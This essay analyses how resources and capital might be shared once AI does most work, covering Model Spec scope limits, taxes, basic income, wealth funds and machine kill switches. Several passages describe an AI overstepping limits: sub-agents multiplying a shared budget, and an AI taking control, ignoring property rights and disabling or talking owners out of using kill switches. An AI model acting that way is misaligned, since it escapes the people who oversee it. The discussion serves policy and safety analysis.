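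OpenAI's rules apply the same idea to single tasks. Under the 2025 Spec, an agent and its user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets what the agent may do, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must ask for approval. In one example, an agent that books a business trip to London has a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. Every scope includes a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents the agent uses must work under the same scope.

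"The same scope" could mean that each sub-agent gets the full limit or that they all share it. If the travel agent used 20 sub-agents and each treated the $4,000 limit as its own, together they could spend $80,000 without any of them exceeding it. A single shared account would prevent this. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version also includes an instruction for GPT not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

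Caps on a large AI system are harder to enforce. A data centre that reaches its energy limit can rent computing power from one in another country, and a factory that reaches its limit on electricity can burn gas. The cap has to cover these substitutes, and someone other than the AI has to measure its use. Even a perfectly enforced cap on the AI's own use would leave more for everyone else but wouldn't determine how to divide it.

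### Decisions that people can undo

Since any of these methods can go wrong, people need ways to reverse what an AI does. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to prefer actions that are easy to undo. For instance, if a user asks the model to clear out old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead of deleting them. An AI that allocated resources could try a new heating rule in one district for a month, or lease land instead of selling it.

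Correcting a rationing decision later can't undo a night someone spent without heating, or help someone who has died for lack of medicine. The AI should therefore be most cautious about cutting necessities, and can experiment more freely with how it allocates holiday homes.

Doing nothing can also be risky. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That usually works for a chatbot, because a user who gets no answer can look elsewhere. But if an AI that runs a city's heating stops, the whole city loses heat. A shutdown timer that runs out on a winter night would cause the same problem.

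An AI that controls distribution needs a fallback that works without it, such as equal rations that people can hand out by a simple rule, and people need to practise using the fallback. Otherwise, people will be afraid to switch the AI off, because they would also lose essentials such as heating.

Appeals correct mistakes one household at a time, so they take time even if people learn of every decision and someone other than the AI hears the appeals. If an AI assesses a million households and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, 20,000 have a good case. If half of those appeal and an office decides 100 cases a day, the last household waits 100 days.

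A second AI could decide appeals faster, but might repeat the first one's mistakes if the same company had trained both. The allocator could instead keep supplying everyone who appeals until their case is decided, though that would give people with weak claims a reason to appeal. Guaranteeing a basic ration during the appeal, with only the extra in dispute, would protect people from the worst mistakes while giving little reward for false claims.

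### Changing the economy first

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that technical methods can solve the problem on their own. They argue that it is also an economic alignment problem, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Today's economy pursues endless growth. It does not reliably serve human needs, since billions of people still lack essentials while humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the estimated limits of what the Earth can safely bear.
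2. The companies that develop AI compete for profit, speed and market share, so they will train it to pursue growth as well.
3. A superintelligence that pursued endless growth might see people as little more than resources for its own expansion.
4. To align AI with human values, people therefore have to align the economy with those values first.

Their alternative is a "post-growth" economy, which aims for wellbeing, equity and staying within ecological limits instead of a larger GDP. Besides satisficing and caps, they discuss universal public services, shorter working hours, maximum incomes and guaranteed jobs in work that markets undervalue, such as environmental restoration. They would change who owns the large AI companies and manage AI as a resource that belongs to everyone. They also prefer specialised tools to autonomous agents. Advanced AI could work out a range of policies, but citizens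 would discuss the options and vote on them directly, so the AI would not choose the distribution rule.

The second step is the weakest, because a company that wants to grow doesn't necessarily train its model to pursue growth. The 2025 Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing revenue for the company, and in one of its examples the model tells a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough.

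The push for growth seems more likely to come from an AI's owner than from the AI itself. An obedient AI in a company that wants to expand will help it expand, whatever the AI wants, and a company that ordered it to stop at "enough" might lose out to its rivals. This version of the argument is stronger because the problem gets worse as AI becomes more obedient. For the same reason, a rulebook that doesn't mention distribution isn't neutral in practice, since the model will mostly serve the aims of whoever can pay for it.

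A post-growth economy wouldn't prevent technical failures. Even an AI serving a well-meaning public agency could leave the five draughty homes cold. The change might also come too late. O'Neill and colleagues cite a forecasting site whose users, as of April 2026, expected the first general AI system in 2032, and few countries have changed the basic aims of their economies in six years. Limits on data centres and rules for AI developers could come sooner, so it would be a mistake to delay them until the rest of the programme is ready.

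### Whether caps rule out abundance

One objection is that caps would create the scarcity that machines were supposed to end. People could probably use far more energy than they do now before the waste heat seriously warmed the planet. A cap at today's level would prevent that growth, and somebody would have to ration the energy it allowed.

O'Neill and colleagues would probably reply that a cap limits energy and materials, not wellbeing. They cite research suggesting that extra income adds little to people's wellbeing once their needs are met, and that putting needs first can improve lives while using fewer resources. They also fear that abundance without limits would cause a consumption boom that ends in ecological collapse. They think communities should decide together what counts as enough, and that real freedom includes limiting one's own desires.

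This is a good answer if abundance means post-scarcity in the weak sense, but not if it means luxuries like Musk's castles. Its merit also depends on what the cap covers. A limit on carbon emissions would allow much more solar power, while a fixed limit on all energy could block the desalination and recycling that would relieve other shortages. A cap that rose as technology became cleaner would give up much less abundance for the same protection.

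Any binding cap also makes the distribution rule matter more, because one person's extra use leaves less for others. If the energy went to the highest bidder, hundreds of people could lose a year's supply to one castle owner, even if total use stayed within the cap.

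## Spreading control of capital so that no single centre decides

One castle owner can outbid hundreds of households only if the households have much less money. If machines did most of the work, people's money would come mainly from capital, meaning the machines, buildings, computing power and other assets that produce income. People could divide up the capital instead of looking for one allocator they could trust. No single owner, office or AI could then set everyone's share.

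Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital, leaving aside how much money a government should raise. The proposals range from the rich giving money away to every citizen owning machines and being able to shut them down.

### Who can cut people off

In the coastal town where one family owns the machines, philanthropy would not change who is in control. Trammell and Ho describe a version that might last, in which robot owners cooperate only with other owners who make a yearly payment to everyone else. But the residents would not be parties to this arrangement, and the owners could renegotiate it among themselves. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

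With a universal basic income, the town council would tax the machines and pay every resident the same amount in cash. The family could no longer stop one critic's parcel, but the council could stop the payments. If it did, residents could vote the councillors out, if elections still worked. The family might also move its machines to a town with lower taxes, and the council would lose its revenue.

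Universal basic services would supply goods and services instead of cash, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states don't provide for everyone. Residents can't gamble away access to a clinic, and a council flat stays affordable when rents rise elsewhere. But the council would choose each resident's food and flat, so it could punish a critic by offering a damp flat without refusing to house anyone.

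A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that belongs to the state. If the council's fund held shares in the family's company, it would collect dividends and vote as a shareholder even if the company moved away. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Norway's fund holds $300,000 per citizen, which would yield about $12,000 a year at a 4 per cent return. The residents would still depend on the council, which could keep the dividends for itself.

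Universal basic capital would give the shares to the residents, who would receive the dividends directly. To cut someone off, the council would have to confiscate property, which is harder to hide than a missed payment and easier to challenge in court. But owning shares doesn't always bring much control. If the family kept 60 per cent of the votes and the residents had 40, the family would always outvote them. Trammell and Ho mention that company rules could let minority shareholders veto certain changes.

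At the far end of the scale, each citizen would own particular equipment fitted with a "kill switch", which would let the owner direct the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. Workers can threaten to strike today because production stops without them, and the switches would give people a similar threat when nobody needed their labour. Residents who owned two-fifths of the town's machines could stop two-fifths of its production, though they would lose their own income while the machines stood idle, as strikers lose their wages.

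Such switches could also do great harm, since somebody with a switch for the water pumps could hold the town to ransom. Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks in building ways to destroy critical infrastructure, and use the idea mainly to show what direct control would look like. A safer device might only pause the machines, and require a tenth of the owners to use their switches together.

| Scheme | Who could cut people off | What people could do |
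|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The owners | Appeal to the owners' goodwill |
| Basic income | The government | Vote, or live on what they had saved |
| Basic services | The government, or whoever runs the services | Vote or appeal |
| Wealth fund | The government | Vote |
| Basic capital | A government that confiscates shares, or majority owners who withhold dividends | Go to court, or use their votes as shareholders |
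| Basic capital with switches | Anyone able to seize the machines or disable the switches | Shut down their machines |

Every scheme except philanthropy offers some protection if an obedient AI serves a few owners. Basic income, basic services and a wealth fund protect people only while those owners don't also control the government. Basic capital could still help for a while even if the owners did control the government, as long as the courts were independent.

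If people had deliberately put an AI in charge of distribution, basic services would protect them least, because the AI would probably run the services. A basic income would at least let people choose what to buy. Basic capital would protect them more, because an inventor the AI had turned down could ask other people for money. An AI that had seized control for its own ends could ignore all these arrangements, except perhaps the switches.

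### Raising the money

Rich countries now raise most of their revenue from wages. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of output and the government taxes them at 30 per cent, collecting 18 per cent of output. If wages fell to a tenth of output, the same tax rate would raise only 3 per cent, while more people would need support.

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would rely on consumption taxes before capital taxes. They show that a constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25 per cent, someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods, so the tax takes a fifth of the money whether it came from a job or an inheritance. A yearly tax on the ordinary return to capital, by contrast, discourages people from building more machines.

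Korinek and Lockwood would treat rents differently. A rent here is any return above what an investor needed to go ahead. If a company would have built a data centre for a 6 per cent return and it earns 30 per cent, a tax on the extra 24 percentage points wouldn't have stopped the project. But a high return may also be the reward for a risky investment that paid off, and a tax office can't easily tell the two apart.

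Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more AI systems, leaving little human spending to tax. Governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to a harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent. At 4 per cent, if capital worth 1,000 earned 100 a year, people would receive 40 and the AI systems would reinvest 60. The capital, and people's income from it, would double about every twelve years.

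A government could also tax the use of AI. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on token use at the point of sale. Auditors would first verify token counts from outside and could later inspect the systems themselves. A country could collect the tax from its own users even if the data centre were abroad. However, tokens are a rough measure of value, because the tax would halve if a model did the same work with half as many tokens.

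Until AI systems absorb much of the economy's output, Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to final consumers. If a mill, a bakery and a shop all paid the tax, it would build up in the price of a loaf, and firms would avoid AI even where it saved resources. They would also delay taxes on robots and computing power until that later stage.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a case for taxing automation sooner. A firm that replaces its workers saves their wages, but those workers then spend less at other firms. Each firm ignores the sales the others lose, so they all automate so much that their own profits fall. In this model, a basic income or a tax on capital income doesn't change the incentive to automate too much. Retraining and giving workers a stake in ownership each weaken it, and a tax on automation removes it.

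The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise revenue and leave out taxes meant to change behaviour. A robot tax could raise money inefficiently and still be worthwhile if mass layoffs were destroying firms' own markets.

AI developers could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, through a voluntary commitment called a windfall clause. A developer that promised half of any annual profit above $1 trillion and then made $3 trillion in a year would owe $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person alive. Such a promise is easy to make while the profits seem remote, but the least generous developers needn't sign, and a developer that became powerful enough might ignore a court that tried to enforce it.

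A fund that already owned shares wouldn't depend on a company keeping its promise. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. In August, *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth. Korinek and Lockwood list wealth funds among the steps to take early, because nobody knows how profitable AI will be. If profits turned out to be enormous, the public would already own part of them.

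### Could AI profits pay for a basic income?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how capable AI would have to become for its profits to fund a basic income without additional taxes or new jobs. The payment is $12,000 a year for every American adult, about 11 per cent of GDP. The public's share of the profits has to cover it:

B/Y = Θ(1 − c)R

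Here B/Y is the payment as a share of GDP, and R is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of capital. The public receives a fraction Θ of capital income, through taxes or ownership, and loses a fraction c of that to running costs.

Capital's share depends on γ, which is how many times more productive AI is at automated tasks than earlier machines were:

R = (γα)^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ)

Nayebi takes most of the values from American data:

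- Machines do a fixed share of tasks, α = 0.42, and no new kinds of work appear.
- One task is a poor substitute for another, σ = 0.66, so the work that machines can't do holds back total output.
- General productivity, A, is 1.07.
- People save 22 per cent of output, which settles the value of capital at about 3.3 times yearly output (κ).
- The public receives 14.5 per cent of capital income, roughly the effective rate of US federal corporate tax.
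- Running costs take 60 per cent, in line with an estimate of OpenAI's profit margins.

With these figures, R is about 0.14 × γ^1.52, and the payment balances when γ is about 5.6. Nayebi therefore concludes that AI needs to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that level in about 2031 if its productivity doubled every two years from 2025, or in about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

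But these figures are inconsistent. After costs, the public receives 0.145 × 0.4, or 5.8 per cent, of capital income. Even if all of GDP went to the owners of capital, the public's share would pay for only about half of the basic income. Paying for all of it would require capital income equal to 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible. The formula can give this result because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed however much AI improves, and has no limit to keep capital's share from rising above 100 per cent.

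With running costs still at 60 per cent, the same equations give these results for larger public shares:

| Public share of capital income | AI productivity needed (γ) | Capital's share of GDP needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% (impossible) |
| 27.5% | 3.6 | 100% |
| 33.3% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 55% |
| 100% | 1.6 | 28% |

The public therefore needs more than 27.5 per cent of capital income, almost twice what it gets now, and no improvement in AI can make up for a smaller share. Nayebi's recommendation to raise the public share to about a third would be enough, but only if all the country's wages came to no more than 17 per cent of GDP. Lower running costs would reduce the share needed. If they were 20 per cent, the public would need at least 13.75 per cent of capital income, so its present share would be just enough if capital received nearly all of GDP.

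Nayebi also finds that a monopoly could fund the payments at a lower level of AI capability, because it would make larger profits for the public to share. Most of that advantage disappears with three to five firms. This advantage is a poor reason to tolerate a monopoly, since everyone's income would then depend on taxing the one company that controlled production.

### Comparing the policies

A policy that gets money to people quickly may give them little control. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies by four criteria that allow for both aims:

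- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- durability across different economic scenarios
- feasibility.

Both are economists at Google DeepMind. Their July essay appears on the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on advanced AI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported the platform's launch in September. The Institute states that its essays aren't Google's official view, but many taxes on AI would fall partly on Google.

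A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies with an automated method and recommends a "least regret" strategy. The strategy relies mainly on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. For example, the government might guarantee everyone $12,000 a year and reduce the payment by 40 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earned $20,000 would receive $4,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $30,000.

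A negative income tax looks durable, because payments rise automatically as wages fall and nobody has to predict how many jobs AI will replace. If wages disappeared, it would be much the same as a basic income. It also looks fairly feasible, since tax offices already record earnings. It looks weakest on agency, because a government could stop the payments as easily as it could stop a basic income.

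*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) similarly considers four scenarios and favours policies that would hold up in all of them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At 5 per cent unemployment, it would make more people eligible for existing capital accounts and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which own small stakes in many companies. At 10 per cent, its priority is more generous unemployment insurance.

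It makes sense to begin with capital because ownership takes a long time to build. Giving each of roughly 260 million American adults as much capital as Norway's fund holds per citizen would take $78 trillion. All private fixed assets in the United States were worth $68 trillion in 2023, according to Nayebi, so basic capital could only supplement other income today. If AI made the capital stock ten times as valuable, less than 12 per cent of it would be enough to give every adult that amount.

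Ownership also starts out very unequal. The richest 10 per cent of Americans owned 93 per cent of US equity by 2024, according to Berggruen and Gardels's *Universal Basic Capital*. If AI raised the value of every share equally, they would receive 93 per cent of the gain.

### If the payments stop

Governments might stop paying people whose work they no longer need. Warnings of an intelligence curse describe this danger, although governments have long supported many people who can't work. Owning capital protects people better than a promise of income, because a later government would have to take the capital away rather than just cut a budget. But a government that controlled the courts and the police could do either.

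People are therefore in the best position to obtain shares while others still need their votes and their work. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution volunteered by AI companies can't work, partly because people tend to win social contracts by forcing the powerful to agree to them. That conclusion seems too strong, since people can keep shares that a company gave them for its own reasons. The argument works better against relying on the company to decide how many shares people get and whether those shares carry votes.

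### If people sell their shares

Residents who sold their shares to the family would soon be back where they started. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold them for very little. A government could prevent this by restricting sales, much as US law stops people from borrowing against their social security. A basic income needs a similar rule, because someone who pledged all future payments to a lender would have nothing to live on.

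Such rules also limit people's freedom. A resident who needed an operation might reasonably prefer the money to the shares. People could buy shares with their basic income, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should choose for them. They suggest three reasons: people may save too little or invest badly, a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and concentrated ownership may threaten everyone else.

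The threat to others is the best reason to restrict sales. If a resident sells a share to the family, both may be satisfied with the price, but every other resident faces a slightly more powerful family. A government could limit how much any one buyer may own, which would still let people sell to one another in an emergency. It would also have to stop the family from buying through relatives and shell companies.

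### If the owners don't act together

Dispersed owners may keep their shares but never use the power that comes with them. Suppose a thousand residents together own most of a company. Reading its accounts takes each of them an evening, and one vote in a thousand is unlikely to change the result. Most will sensibly not bother to vote, and the managers will do as they like. Kill switches have the same problem, because a resident who shuts down one machine loses income but barely slows production.

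A wealth fund can employ people to read company accounts and vote on everyone's behalf. Trammell and Ho note that an aggressive, democratically run fund might in some ways give citizens more control than scattered shares would. But the fund's directors would be a new centre of power. Index funds have a similar drawback, since the fund manager usually casts the votes. Capital accounts that held only index funds could therefore make everyone richer while giving a few fund managers most of the control.

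One compromise would be to have several competing funds and let each citizen move their shares between them. A fund that voted against its members' interests could lose members, and no single board would decide for the whole country. This would work less well if all the funds took advice from the same AI.

### If rich countries share only at home

In slides posted by the Bank of England, Korinek says the challenge is most severe for the distribution of income between countries. A wealth fund in one country has no duty to people in another, and the countries with the largest AI companies will have the most to tax.

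Token taxes would let other countries collect some revenue from foreign companies, but perhaps not much. Suppose a country of 50 million people buys $2 billion of AI services a year. A 10 per cent tax would raise $200 million, or $4 per person. If AI had also destroyed the country's export industries, its people would have less to spend on AI. Irwin and colleagues also discuss how to stop the leading AI powers from vetoing such taxes.

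Foreign shares could bring in more, because a national fund receives dividends wherever the company does business. A poor country could buy shares in AI companies before they grew, but it has little money to spare and would suffer if the investment failed. The companies' home governments could also freeze its holdings in a dispute. A windfall clause could pay people everywhere, but only if the company had promised this and its government let the money leave the country.

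### If an AI takes control

An AI that had taken control for its own ends would have no reason to respect people's shareholdings. Property rights work because courts, banks and police enforce them, and such an AI would control these institutions or be able to ignore them. Taxes would fail for the same reason. The yearly tax on AI systems' capital, for example, assumes that the systems obey the government.

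Kill switches might do more, because they act on the machines themselves. An AI that still depended on people's machines would have to disable the switches, or persuade the owners not to use them, before it could safely take over. The switches would be useless once the AI had built enough machines without them, and a capable AI might get round them much earlier.

Dispersed control could make a takeover harder if different owners ran AI systems trained by different developers, since the other systems could resist one that went rogue. But spreading ownership doesn't by itself create that variety, because a million people with shares in the same AI company together own only one AI system.
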